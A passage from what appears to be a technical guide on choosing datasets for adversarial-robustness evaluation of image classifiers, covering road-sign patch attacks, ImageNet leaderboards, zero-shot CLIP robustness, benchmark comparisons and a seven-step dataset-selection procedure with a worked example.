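Robustness is harder to prove for larger networks, images and budgets, which probably explains the choice of 1/255. Image size alone would justify only halving the budget from 8/255 to 4/255, which keeps the largest possible ℓ2 change the same because a 64 × 64 image has four times as many values as a 32 × 32 one. A Tiny ImageNet score at 1/255 should not appear in the same column as scores at 8/255.

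### Patches on road signs

The GTSRB scores above come from pixel-level attacks, but someone trying to fool passing cars is more likely to put a sticker on the sign. A sticker can completely change the part of the image it covers but not the rest, and it has to work across many distances, angles and lighting conditions. The car also has to find the sign in a street scene first, a step that GTSRB's cropped images leave out.

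Printing and photographing stickers is slow, so most physical tests use few signs. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) built a compromise called *REAP*, which adds patches by computer to 14,651 real signs in street photographs from around the world. For each sign, the benchmark stores how to tilt the patch to match the sign's angle and how to adjust its brightness. The adjustment is

new patch = α × patch + β

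where β is a dark pixel value on the real sign (the 20th percentile) and α is the difference between that and a bright one (the 80th percentile). On a sign in shadow whose values are mostly between 0.1 and 0.4, α is 0.3 and β is 0.1, so a black-and-white patch turns into two shades of dark grey.

To check the simulation's realism, the team photographed 44 pairs of real signs with and without a printed patch. The simulated patches differed from the photographed ones by about 0.11 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. That error is small enough for a bold pattern but more than three times the usual budget of 8/255, so the method would not be useful for simulating faint changes.

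The attacker designs one patch for each class of sign, using five sample images and full access to the detector. The table shows the percentage of signs that two types of detector missed or misread, with and without adversarial training on patches.

| Patch | Faster R-CNN, undefended | Faster R-CNN, defended | YOLOF, undefended | YOLOF, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 3.1 | 18.5 | 21.0 |
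| 10 × 10 inches | 15.4 | 3.8 | 33.7 | 22.5 |
| 10 × 20 inches | 22.4 | 6.1 | 42.7 | 27.1 |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | 50.0 | 13.9 | 72.8 | 57.7 |

Undefended detectors still read most signs correctly when a conspicuous 10-inch patch is added, whereas small pixel changes defeat undefended classifiers nearly every time. Adversarial training removed most of the remaining harm from the smaller patches. Oddly, after adversarial training a third detector, DINO, missed 9.4% of plain signs but only 1.8% of signs with the small patch. Hingun and colleagues suspect that it had overfitted to the patches it saw in training, so its low miss rates on patched signs are weak evidence of robustness. On a simpler, 11-class version of the benchmark, designing a separate patch for each picture raised the attack's success rate against the defended Faster R-CNN from 5.1% to 16.0%.

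Simpler simulations overestimate how often attacks succeed. The small patch beat the undefended Faster R-CNN 73.1% of the time when the team pasted a drawing of a sign onto street photographs, as earlier studies had done, but only 39.2% of the time on real signs. For the defended version, the rates were 43.9% and 5.1%. The class of sign most vulnerable to an attack also differed between the two tests.

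Lighting accounted for more of the difference than viewing angle did. Without the brightness adjustment, the attack's success rate rose by 23 points against YOLOF and 14 against Faster R-CNN. Shadow therefore weakens a sticker attack, because the sticker darkens and loses contrast along with the sign, but it helps an attacker who has a fixed pixel budget.

### Tests on commercial cars

A detector is only one part of a car's sign-reading system. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published sticker attacks on four car models from best-selling US brands. They used stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs, and designed the stickers on publicly available detectors because the cars' own software is secret. Two of the 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and detector worked, a success rate of 6.67%, compared with an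 average of 51.6% in the original papers.

The team's versions of three attacks succeeded 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of the time on the research models used in the original papers, close to or above the published rates, so faulty copies of the attacks don't explain the failures on the cars. One of the attacks also worked every time against a particular function of the cars. Thirty combinations on four cars are too few to make the 6.67% success rate precise, but enough to show that an attack's success on a research model doesn't reliably predict its success on the road.

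Much of the explanation seems to lie in how the cars remember signs. Once a car has detected a sign, it keeps the result until it has passed the sign, however long that takes. An attacker who wants to hide a sign therefore has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it, while an attacker who wants the car to see a false sign has to succeed only once. If each of n moments gives the attacker an independent chance p, the probabilities are

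hiding a real sign: pⁿ

showing a false sign: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.5 and five moments, the attacker hides a real sign 3% of the time and makes a false one appear 97% of the time. Successive views of a sign are not independent, so actual rates will be less extreme. Still, when Wang and colleagues accounted for this memory, some attacks with published success rates of about 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time, even with full access to the model.

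Pixel-level tests on GTSRB are still useful despite these results, because they measure a weakness of the classifier and can compare defences on thousands of images at low cost. The road test measures whether a particular attack succeeds against the camera, detector, classifier and memory together. A car maker might fix the classifier and still be exposed to false signs, while the memory might protect a car with a fragile classifier from attacks that hide signs. Claims about the safety of a sign reader therefore need a road test, and REAP is a cheaper place to start.

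### The small-image datasets compared

The table gives robust accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks at ε = 8/255, measured with AutoAttack unless noted. "Small network" means the ResNet-18 from the four-dataset comparison, trained without extra images. The cost column gives the number of test images times the pixels per image, divided by the same product for CIFAR-10. This is only a rough guide to running time, because robust images take longer to attack than fragile ones.

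| Dataset | Training images per class | Robust accuracy | Relative cost | Best use | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 45% (small network), 75% (best) | 1 | Comparing a defence with many published ones | Scores depend heavily on synthetic training images |
| GTSRB | About 200 to over 2,000 | 58% (small network) | 1.3 | Varied light and distance, with a real safety use | Thirty frames per sign, and inconsistent splits and preparation |
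| SVHN | About 7,300 on average, plus extra images | 46% to 49% (small network) | 2.6 | Effect of more real training data | PGD overestimates robustness |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | About 43% (strong network, custom attack) | 1 | Similar classes and few images of each | Many duplicates |
| CINIC-10 | 9,000 | No standard figure | 9, or 1 with a sample of 10,000 | Same classes in pictures from another source | Contains CIFAR-10's own images |
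| STL-10 | 500, plus unlabelled images | 33% to 35% (small network) | 7.2 | Scarce labels | Image size and training set size change together |
| Tiny ImageNet | 500 | No standard figure | 4 | Many classes at moderate cost | Budgets vary, and some papers use only 1/255 |

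## ImageNet and collections of many datasets

Unlike most small-image datasets, ImageNet has full-size photographs and 1,000 classes. More than a hundred of the classes are dog breeds, so a defence that looks strong on ten classes may fail when the most similar wrong class is another breed of terrier. Anyone can also download many networks already trained on ImageNet. Hesse and colleagues could compare 326 models because they chose only tests that needed no retraining. In November 2026, Reznik and colleagues still took their robust classifiers from two public ImageNet collections, RobustBench and ARES-Bench.

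### What the larger photographs cost

ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images. At 224 × 224 pixels, they contain about 1,250 times as many pixels as CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Adversarial training further multiplies the computation, by roughly 11 if it uses ten PGD steps per batch and roughly 4 if it uses three.

Researchers often weaken the training attack on ImageNet to save computation. *Generalist++* (2025), which proposes a way to preserve more clean accuracy in adversarial training, cut the attack from ten steps to three for its ImageNet experiments. If a method does worse on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, the weaker training attack may be part of the reason. The paper also used an ℓ2 budget of 64/255, or about 0.25, which is so small for photographs of this size that a good score is little evidence of robustness.

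Testing costs more too. RobustBench's 5,000 ImageNet pictures have about 25 times as many pixels as the whole CIFAR-10 test set.

### The best score at ε = 4/255

The highest robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 appears to be 71.0%, from a system called AdvXL. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) report that AdvXL beat the previous record by 11.4 points. RobustBench's table, which the software index Ecosyste.ms keeps a copy of, doesn't include AdvXL, and its highest figure is 59.68%.

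| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AdvXL, largest version | 83.9% | 71.0% |
| Best on RobustBench (a Swin-L transformer) | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| An adversarially trained ResNet-50 from 2020 | 64.02% | 34.96% |
| Undefended ResNet-50 | 76.52% | 0.00% |

AdvXL leads the table, but it was trained on far more data than the other models. According to figures Wang and colleagues published with the code, the model first processed 5.12 billion training samples, counting repeats, at only 84 × 84 pixels, equivalent to 4,000 passes over ImageNet. It then processed 38.4 million samples at 224 × 224 and 6.4 million at 336 × 336. An 84 × 84 image has a seventh as many pixels as a 224 × 224 one, which made such a long first stage practical. AdvXL's 71.0% is good evidence that scale helps, but it doesn't show that its training method is better than the others in the table.

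The order of the models below AdvXL is uncertain. The top five models on RobustBench are within 1.2 points of one another, and some are variations on the same network. Bunzel reports 62.12% as the highest score on this leaderboard, for a Swin-L with the MeanSparse step. RobustBench now lists that model at 58.92%, presumably because of the same kind of stronger attack that lowered MeanSparse's score on CIFAR-10.

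### Subsets with fewer classes

A subset of ImageNet's classes keeps the full-size photographs and takes much less compute to train on. It also has fewer test images, since the validation set has only 50 pictures per class. The table gives the 95% margin of error for a robust accuracy of 50%, assuming the subset keeps every picture of its classes.

| Classes | Training images | Validation images | Margin |
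|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.28 million | 50,000 | ±0.4 points |
| 100 | 128,000 | 5,000 | ±1.4 points |
| 50 | 64,000 | 2,500 | ±2.0 points |
| 10 | 12,800 | 500 | ±4.4 points |

A ten-class subset of ImageNet has a quarter as many training images as CIFAR-10, which seriously handicaps adversarial training. Its test set is also too small to detect a gain of two or three percentage points, unless the two models being compared fail on nearly the same images. Researchers who train from scratch can enlarge the test set by holding out some of the training images.

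Scores on two ImageNet subsets are comparable only if the subsets have the same classes, since ten dog breeds are much harder to tell apart than ten unrelated objects.

Instead of training a new network, a tester can sometimes take an existing 1,000-class model and ignore its scores for every class outside the subset. This can only raise robust accuracy on the remaining pictures, because it removes wrong answers that an attacker could aim for. As with merged classes, the tester has to run a new attack.

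### ARES-Bench

ARES-Bench, introduced by Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, was the broadest ImageNet comparison of its time. They built it partly to resolve a disagreement between two earlier studies. One had found transformers more robust than convolutional networks, the older type that slides small filters across an image, and the other had found no difference. Liu and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the studies' different perturbation budgets, so they drew a robustness curve under AutoAttack for each of 55 models, using 1,000 random validation images.

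With perturbations of up to 4/255, the best transformer had a robust accuracy of 62.3% and the best convolutional network, a recent design called ConvNeXt, had 60.1%. An adversarially trained ResNet-50, which is an older and smaller convolutional network, reached 34.1%. The age and size of the design therefore mattered more than whether it was a transformer.

The curves also showed that the ranking of two ResNet-152 models changed with the attack budget, which a test at a single budget would have missed. Under attack at 4/255, the model trained against changes of 4/255 scored 46.7%, while the one trained against changes of 16/255 scored 41.0%. At 8/255, the model trained against the larger changes did better.

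Ten of the adversarially trained models also appear on RobustBench, which makes it possible to check how much the sample of images affects the results. All figures are percentages.

| Model | ARES-Bench, 1,000 images | RobustBench, 5,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | 62.3 | 59.56 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 60.1 | 58.48 |
| Swin-B | 57.3 | 56.16 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 56.8 | 55.82 |
| XCiT-L12 | 49.6 | 47.60 |
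| XCiT-M12 | 47.0 | 45.24 |
| XCiT-S12 | 43.1 | 41.78 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 41.7 | 38.14 |
| ResNet-50, first version | 36.9 | 34.96 |
| ResNet-50, second version | 30.9 | 29.22 |

Every model scored higher on the smaller sample, by 1.9 points on average, so those 1,000 images were slightly easier. The ten models rank in the same order in both columns.

Liu and colleagues also tested training settings, which earlier research on adversarial training had mostly tuned on small datasets such as CIFAR-10. One result contradicted that work. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, had seemed to help on the small datasets, but increasing it on ImageNet lowered a Swin-S transformer's robust accuracy from 55.4% to 53.7%. The type of network changed along with the dataset, so the images may not be the cause. With 1,000 test images, the 1.7-point drop could also be due to chance unless the two models'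 results differed on fewer than about 8% of them.

### One model attacked on many datasets

An ordinary classifier knows only the classes it trained on, so testing a defence on six datasets means training six networks. Models that match images to text avoid this. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the best known. It has one network f that turns an image into a list of numbers and another, g, that does the same for a phrase. To classify a picture x, the tester writes a phrase tₖ for each class, such as "a photo of a beagle", and takes

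predicted class = the k for which cos(f(x), g(tₖ)) is largest

where cos measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. Changing the phrases changes the classes, with no new training. This is zero-shot classification. The attack works as before, with PGD changing x to push the correct phrase's score below another's.

Mao, Geng and colleagues introduced the robustness version of this test in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (2022). Their method, TeCoA, trains CLIP further on attacked images while keeping each one close to the phrase for its correct class. They trained on ImageNet, then attacked the model on ImageNet and 15 other datasets. Compared with the original CLIP, robust accuracy rose by an average of more than 31 points. The usual collections differ widely in subject and in number of classes:

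| Collection | Pictures | Classes | Score of a constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256 | Everyday objects | About 256 | Depends on the largest class |
| Food101 | Dishes | 101 | 1% |
| FGVC-Aircraft | Aircraft of similar models | 100 | 1% |
| DTD (Describable Textures Dataset) | Textures, such as "striped" | 47 | 2% |
| EuroSAT | Satellite pictures of land | 10 | About 10% |
| PatchCamelyon | Microscope images of tissue | 2 | 50% |

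Recent scores are low and depend heavily on the dataset. In February 2026, Wizwand's *Robust Image Classification on ImageNet-1K*, a software-compiled table of results from papers, listed the accuracy of four zero-shot methods under 100-step PGD: 2.51% for TGA-ZSR, 2.38% for PMG-AFT, 2.11% for SAFT-L and 0.58% for TeCoA. Wizwand's wider table, *robust image classification*, lists best results of 16.76% on Tiny ImageNet, from TGA-ZSR, and 19.15% on Caltech-256, from SAFT-L, which was only third on ImageNet.

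These figures need checking against the original papers, because the wider table also gives an impossible robust accuracy of 213% on Food101. If they are right, this kind of model scores close to the lowest possible robust accuracy on ImageNet. The top two methods differ there by 0.13 percentage points, which would be six or seven images out of 5,000. Caltech-256 would separate the methods better.

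Testers should also say which dataset the model trained on last, because a score on that dataset isn't a zero-shot result. They should report clean accuracy next to every robust score, because a model that can't tell two aircraft apart in unaltered photographs will fail under attack whatever its defence.

### What an average hides

Papers often reduce a collection to one average. ARES-Bench includes an example with unattacked images. Besides the attacks, Liu and colleagues tested every model on ten sets of unaltered or naturally changed pictures. The table gives some of the results for ConvNeXt-L, in percentages. (The figure for corruptions is a score in which higher is better, not an accuracy.)

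| Test set | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation images | 84.3 | 78.1 |
| Objects at unusual angles and on unusual backgrounds | 27.1 | 17.7 |
| Photographs chosen because they fooled a ResNet-50 | 41.3 | 14.1 |
| Fog, blur, noise and other corruptions | 55.4 | 40.7 |
| Art, cartoons and other renditions | 53.5 | 59.4 |
| Black-and-white sketches | 40.1 | 45.1 |
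| Average of all ten sets | 51.0 | 44.4 |

Adversarial training lowers the average score by 6.6 points, but it helps with drawings and does great harm with difficult photographs. Which of these effects matters more depends on the use. The average also overweights one kind of test, because three of its ten equally weighted scores come from near-copies: ImageNet's validation images, the same images with revised labels, and a newer set that imitates them.

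Averages of robust accuracy have a further problem when the number of classes varies. Here are two invented models with the same average:

| | Food101 | FGVC-Aircraft | EuroSAT | Textures | PatchCamelyon | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 | 10 | 25 | 20 | 55 | 28 |
| Model B | 60 | 1 | 10 | 19 | 50 | 28 |

Model B does no better than a constant answer on aircraft, satellite pictures and tissue. If each score is rescaled so that a constant answer gets 0, the averages are still close, at 0.17 for A and 0.15 for B. The lowest rescaled score separates the models (0.09 for A and 0 for B), as does the geometric mean (0.15 for A and 0 for B). It is safest to report each dataset in its own column.

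Collections like these could show whether conclusions from everyday photographs hold for medical or satellite images. RobustBench and ARES-Bench can't show this because they contain neither kind, and an average that includes a single satellite score can't show it either. There is reason to expect differences, because many medical scans are grey and low in contrast, which helps an attacker with a fixed perturbation budget, and a diagnosis may depend on a faint texture that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore. It is not known whether defences would rank differently on such images.

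### PRBench

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained separate networks for each dataset in *PRBench*, rather than testing one model on many datasets. Their benchmark has 229 models, covering 13 training methods and ten types of network. The seven datasets are MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CINIC-10, Tiny ImageNet and a 50-class subset of ImageNet.

The benchmark's main subject is probabilistic robustness, the chance that a model stays correct when the change is random instead of hostile:

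PR(x) = probability that f(x + δ) = y, for a random δ within the budget

Three of the sixteen ways to move every pixel by 0.1 change the four-pixel classifier's answer. If all sixteen are equally likely, the image's probabilistic robustness is 13/16, or about 81%. The same image counts as a failure for robust accuracy, because an attacker would choose one of those three.

Some methods train networks on randomly changed images to improve probabilistic robustness directly. Zhang and colleagues found that adversarial training usually did better on both adversarial and probabilistic robustness. The methods that used random changes kept more clean accuracy, and their performance dropped less between training images and new ones. A hybrid method combined the advantages of both approaches but took longer to train.

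This finding is more reliable for covering seven datasets instead of one. But it compares two families of methods that differ a great deal, so it is weaker evidence about whether one form of adversarial training that narrowly beats another on CIFAR-10 will also beat it on SVHN. The 229 models also cover only a quarter of the 910 possible combinations of method, network and dataset, so a fair comparison between two datasets has to use pairs of method and network that appear on both.

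### The clean accuracy that robust models give up

The price of robustness depends on the dataset too. Papers usually report a defended model's clean accuracy without saying what an undefended one would reach. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel fills that gap for 186 models on four RobustBench leaderboards by computing

gap = clean accuracy of the robust model − clean accuracy of an undefended model

The table gives average gaps in percentage points. The last column uses only models for which Bunzel found a published score for exactly the same type of network.

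| Leaderboard | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to the best undefended model | Gap to the same network, undefended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | −12.0 | −7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | −7.7 | −4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | −29.5 | −14.0 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | −17.9 | −8.5 (30 models) |

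The last column gives the fairer comparison. The best undefended ImageNet model, CoCa, reaches 91.0%, but it was also trained on billions of other images, so the gap between it and a small robust network reflects both the accuracy lost to the defence and the accuracy gained from more data. *VanillaBench* also lists a reference score for undefended models trained without extra data, but that score is also 91.0%, so CoCa appears to have been included in that group by mistake.

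By the fairer measure, robustness lowers clean accuracy by about eight points on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and about 14 on CIFAR-100. Using the CIFAR-10 figure alone would therefore underestimate the loss on a task with many similar classes and few images of each. However, the CIFAR-100 figure comes from ten models, and the perturbation budget for ImageNet is half that for the CIFAR datasets.

Bunzel concludes that no robust model matches even the median undefended model on ImageNet, at 82.6%. This holds for the models on the leaderboard, but AdvXL reaches 83.9%, so extra data can make up for much of the lost accuracy.

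### Do rankings carry over?

Large differences between defences usually carry over from one photograph dataset to another, but small ones often don't. The best evidence comes from models that appear on more than one leaderboard. The Spearman rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree:

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones about 0, and opposite ones −1.

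Of the 38 models in RobustBench's CIFAR-100 table, 31 have a counterpart in its CIFAR-10 table with the same training method and nearly always the same type of network. The squared differences between their ranks sum to 606.5, which gives a Spearman correlation of ρ = 1 − 3,639/29,760 ≈ 0.88. The next table gives the same correlation for other groups, all calculated from published scores.

| Rankings compared | Models | Rank correlation |
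|---|---|---|
| Two samples of ImageNet pictures (ARES-Bench and RobustBench) | 10 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 31 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, without three XCiT transformers | 28 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, only models with 56% to 58.1% on CIFAR-10 | 13 | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, matched by method only | 9 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, matched by method only | 6 | 1.00 |

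The correlation of 0.88 between the two CIFAR datasets depends on the wide range of scores, from 50.7% to 70.7% on CIFAR-10. Among the 13 models that score within two points of one another on CIFAR-10, the ranking on CIFAR-10 is only weakly related to the ranking on CIFAR-100. Some of this is due to chance in which images were chosen for the test sets, since each score has a margin of error of about one point.

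Of the 465 possible pairs of models, 61, or about one in eight, change order between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The largest CIFAR-10 gap that reverses is 6.6 points, between XCiT-L12, a transformer, and a large WideResNet. XCiT-L12 trails by 57.58% to 64.20% on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table but leads by 35.08% to 34.64% on CIFAR-100. If the three transformers are excluded, no pair more than 4.3 points apart on CIFAR-10 changes order.

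The smallest transformer rises from 24th to 11th of the 31. All three transformers used extra training data, which may matter more when each class has only 500 images. That can't be the full explanation, because a WideResNet that was also pretrained on other images falls two places. A change in network type is therefore a reason to test again, even when the lead is large.

The ImageNet comparisons are weaker. Only nine methods appear on both the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tables, mostly with different networks, and using the smaller CIFAR-10 network for one of them raises the correlation to 0.93. Several entries are also closely related, such as three sizes of XCiT, and a larger version of a network tends to do better on every dataset. Reznik and colleagues dropped seven of the 24 top ImageNet models from their test set because those seven were the same as, or related to, four models already in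 the study. By that standard, the nine methods provide fewer than nine independent observations.

All these models were also strong enough that someone submitted them to a leaderboard. The datasets all show everyday things, so the correlations are no evidence about digits, road signs or scans. In the four-dataset comparison that included road signs, one reweighting method helped on SVHN but not on CIFAR-10.

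Changing how the images are altered can change a ranking of models more than changing the dataset. Croce and colleagues give an example with four CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. The undefended model classified 74.4% correctly, and the three robust ones 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Under AutoAttack, the same models, in the same order, score 0%, 49.25%, 59.53% and 53.42%. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is −0.8. Four models are very few, but the undefended one goes from first place to last on the same dataset.

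## A procedure for choosing a dataset

The choice of dataset matters most when the reported improvement is small, because small differences between defences often don't carry over to other images. The checklist in the best-known guide to robustness testing, published by Carlini and colleagues in 2019, covers threat models, attacks and reporting, but has no item on which images to use.

The checklist covers datasets only indirectly. The number of attack steps should suit the images. On CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, with changes limited to 8/255 per pixel, an attack with full access to the model usually stops improving within 100 to 1,000 steps of 1/255, which a tester can check by doubling the number of steps. How much an image can change and still be recognizable also depends on the dataset. People can often still read an MNIST digit after changes of 0.3 per pixel, but changes of 0.2 make most CIFAR-10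 pictures unrecognizable.

Since then, AutoAttack and RobustBench have made CIFAR-10 the default choice, and researchers have learned how much pixel values, classes and image size affect the score. They have also learned that a sensible dataset doesn't make up for a poor attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) designed a separate attack for each of thirteen published defences and defeated them all. At least nine of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10, and the robust accuracy of one of those fell from 50.0% to 0.16%. AutoAttack only partly succeeded against two defences that these attacks broke completely.

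### Seven steps

The thresholds in this table are rules of thumb. No published standard exists for them.

| Step | Pass condition | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the question | One sentence names the defences to compare or the system to assess, and says what the attacker can do | Split the test if it has two questions |
| 2. Match the images to the use | For a deployed system, the subject, camera and lighting match. For a comparison, the images are of a kind the defence is for | Collect images from the system itself, or narrow the claim |
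| 3. Run a pilot with three models | Robust accuracy rises by at least 5 points from the undefended model to the standard one, and again to the strong one. The standard model is 10 points above a constant answer, and the strong one 10 points below its own clean accuracy | Scores too low: reduce the budget. Scores too high: add other kinds of attack, or change dataset |
| 4. Show attacked images to people | Their accuracy drops by less than 5 points, margin of error included | Reduce the budget, or give scores with and without the misread images |
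| 5. Check size, balance and labels | The margin of error is smaller than the gain the tester hopes to find, and the test set has few duplicates or wrong labels | Add images, average the score class by class, correct the labels, or change dataset |
| 6. Check cost, licence and baselines | Three training runs per method fit the computing budget, the licence allows the use, and rival defences have scores under the same attack | Use a smaller network or fewer classes, or retrain the rivals |
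| 7. Choose a second dataset | It differs from the first in a property that the tester can name, and passes steps 3 to 6 | Alter that property in a copy of the first dataset |

The licence check takes minutes, so the tester can do it as soon as they have a shortlist. ImageNet's terms, for example, allow only non-commercial research and teaching.

*SORA* (2026), which proposes a form of adversarial training that needs less computation, illustrates steps 2 and 5. The team wanted medical images because errors in diagnosis matter, and chose PathMNIST and TissueMNIST because they resemble the CIFAR datasets in image size and number of images. It excluded another dataset because its labels were noisy. The team also reports that it chose from a short list in limited time and did not search for datasets that favoured its method.

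### The pilot test

A pilot needs about 1,000 test images and three models: an undefended one, one with standard adversarial training, and the strongest available. CIFAR-10 passes easily on existing scores. An undefended model has a robust accuracy of 0.00%. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) reports 44.33% for a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training. The best network of Bartoldson and colleagues has 73.71%, with 93.68% clean accuracy.

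The 5-point rule comes from the sample size, since two scores near 50% on separate samples of 1,000 images can differ by 4.4 points by chance. The comparison with clean accuracy identifies datasets on which the attack has almost no effect. The outline version of Fashion-MNIST would fail this check, because its robust accuracy of 86.6% is within a point of its clean accuracy. A tester who looked only at the 86.6% might think robust accuracy could rise by another 13 points.

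The undefended model is used to test the attack. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* reports that PGD at ε = 0.03 lowered AlexNet's accuracy on GTSRB by 47.38%, far more than FGSM did. The undefended network still kept roughly half its accuracy, so a tester who saw this in a pilot should try more steps and then AutoAttack before trusting any other score.

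The robustness ranking of undefended networks is a poor guide to the ranking of defended ones. In *Robust NAS under adversarial training*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained 6,466 small network designs and compared their PGD scores with those from an earlier study that had trained the same designs without adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.38. A pilot that tested only undefended networks would therefore provide little evidence about whether the dataset can distinguish stronger defences from weaker ones.

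One training run per model may not be enough either. In Pan and Yao's tests, the ELLE method averaged 32.46% accuracy under AutoAttack over three runs, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points. Those figures fit two normal runs and one that collapsed. Such collapses, known as catastrophic overfitting, are a known fault of fast adversarial training, which saves time by training on single-step attacks. The model suddenly loses nearly all its robustness to stronger attacks while its clean accuracy stays high.

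When every score in a comparison of defences is near zero, the tester should reduce the perturbation budget and keep the attack as strong as possible within it. An attack with too few steps favours whichever defence hides its gradients best. *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (2025) did weaken the attack on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, adjusting its settings by hand until accuracy was neither too high nor too low. That was reasonable because the study was about picking out harmful images from a mixed set.

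### How many people and which pictures

The human check needs more pictures than one might expect. If people label 95% of 500 unaltered and 500 attacked images correctly, the margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.95 × 0.05 / 500) ≈ 0.027, or 2.7 points

so an observed drop of two points would just pass. The unaltered pictures also need a look beforehand. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for having people judge attacked images, found that many ImageNet pictures have coloured borders or filters, or are collages or screenshots. People may take these for signs of tampering. It rejected a popular test set from a 2017 competition partly because some of its images have watermarks.

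CIFAR-10 at 8/255 probably fails this step for the strongest models. In the human study by Bartoldson and colleagues, human accuracy dropped by about 25 points on the 2,629 images that had fooled the network. Even if it didn't drop on the rest, that is 6.6 points over the whole test set. With a lower budget, the tester couldn't compare results with nearly all published scores, so it is better to keep 8/255 and report a second score that excludes the images people misread.

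### A worked choice

Suppose a team has a new kind of fast adversarial training and 60 GPU hours to test it. The team wants to know whether its method beats others that use similar compute, and hopes for a gain of two points. It is choosing among MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The team, its budget and every figure marked † are illustrative.

The question is a comparison of defences, so the images don't have to match a product. The method is for photographs, though, which already counts against MNIST. The pilot gives these percentages:

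| Dataset and budget | Undefended, robust | Standard, robust | Strong, robust | Strong, clean | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0† | 91† | 95† | 99† | Fails |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0 | 44 | 74 | 94 | Passes |
| GTSRB, 8/255 | 12† | 57† | 66† | 91† | Passes |
| ImageNet subset, 4/255 | 0† | 42† | 68† | 86† | Passes |

On MNIST, the strong model is only four points above the standard one and four points below its own clean accuracy. The team can still use MNIST as a first filter that takes little compute.

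For the human check on GTSRB, the raters get a chart of the 43 signs so that the test doesn't measure whether they know German road signs. Their accuracy drops by two points†, and the result on the ImageNet subset is similar†. CIFAR-10 has the problem with misread images described above, and the team decides to report both scores.

The team then checks sample sizes, assuming that its method and the best rival will disagree on 8%† of images. The margin of error on the gain is then ±0.6 points for CIFAR-10's 10,000 images and ±0.8 for the subset's 5,000. For GTSRB it is between ±0.5 and ±2.7, because many of its test images show the same sign. A two-point gain could fall within that margin, so GTSRB can't be the main dataset.

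That leaves CIFAR-10 and the ImageNet subset, and the team chooses between them by computing time. Pan and Yao's training times for fast methods on CIFAR-10 are mostly between half an hour and 50 minutes, against 1.9 hours for standard adversarial training. The team will train its own method and one rival method three times each, at 45 minutes† a run, and allow two hours† for each AutoAttack test. On CIFAR-10, this takes about 17 hours. The subset has 2.6 times as many training images, and a ResNet-18 needs about three times as much computation for each one, so the same plan takes about 57 hours. That fits the budget but leaves no time for a second dataset. The team would also find few published scores for rival methods on exactly those 100 classes.

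The team chooses CIFAR-10 first and GTSRB second, which takes a further 19 hours. The property it names is how much the objects within a class vary. GTSRB also differs from CIFAR-10 in having less contrast and very unequal class sizes, so a poor result on GTSRB wouldn't show which difference caused it. The team reserves its last 24 hours for that case, enough to repeat the CIFAR-10 test with unequal class sizes.

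The team's method gains 1.5 points† on CIFAR-10 and 0.2† on GTSRB. The team can say that the method beats its rival on CIFAR-10 with equal compute, but it can't say whether the method helps on road signs, because the margin of error on GTSRB is too wide.

If the same team were building a sign reader, it would rule out CIFAR-10 as the main dataset at step 2. It would test first on GTSRB, keeping the dark photographs, and then test with stickers on whole street scenes. The team could still use CIFAR-10 to check that its training and attack code reproduces a published score.

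### One standard dataset or several

The main reason to stay with one standard dataset is that it makes results easier to compare. RobustBench offers more than 80 robust models for download, and Fenaux and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 and ImageNet partly because so many attacks and defended models are public. Many people have also tried to break models on these datasets, so mistakes in the attacks are more likely to have been found.

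Defences are hard to compare when studies use different datasets. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) found 61 datasets in 53 studies on tabular data, such as bank records, and 32 of the datasets appeared in only one study. In *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, Carlini (2018) gives the example of an absurd comparison in which someone prefers a simple network to a modern one because the simple one gets 99% on MNIST and the modern one gets 95% on CIFAR.

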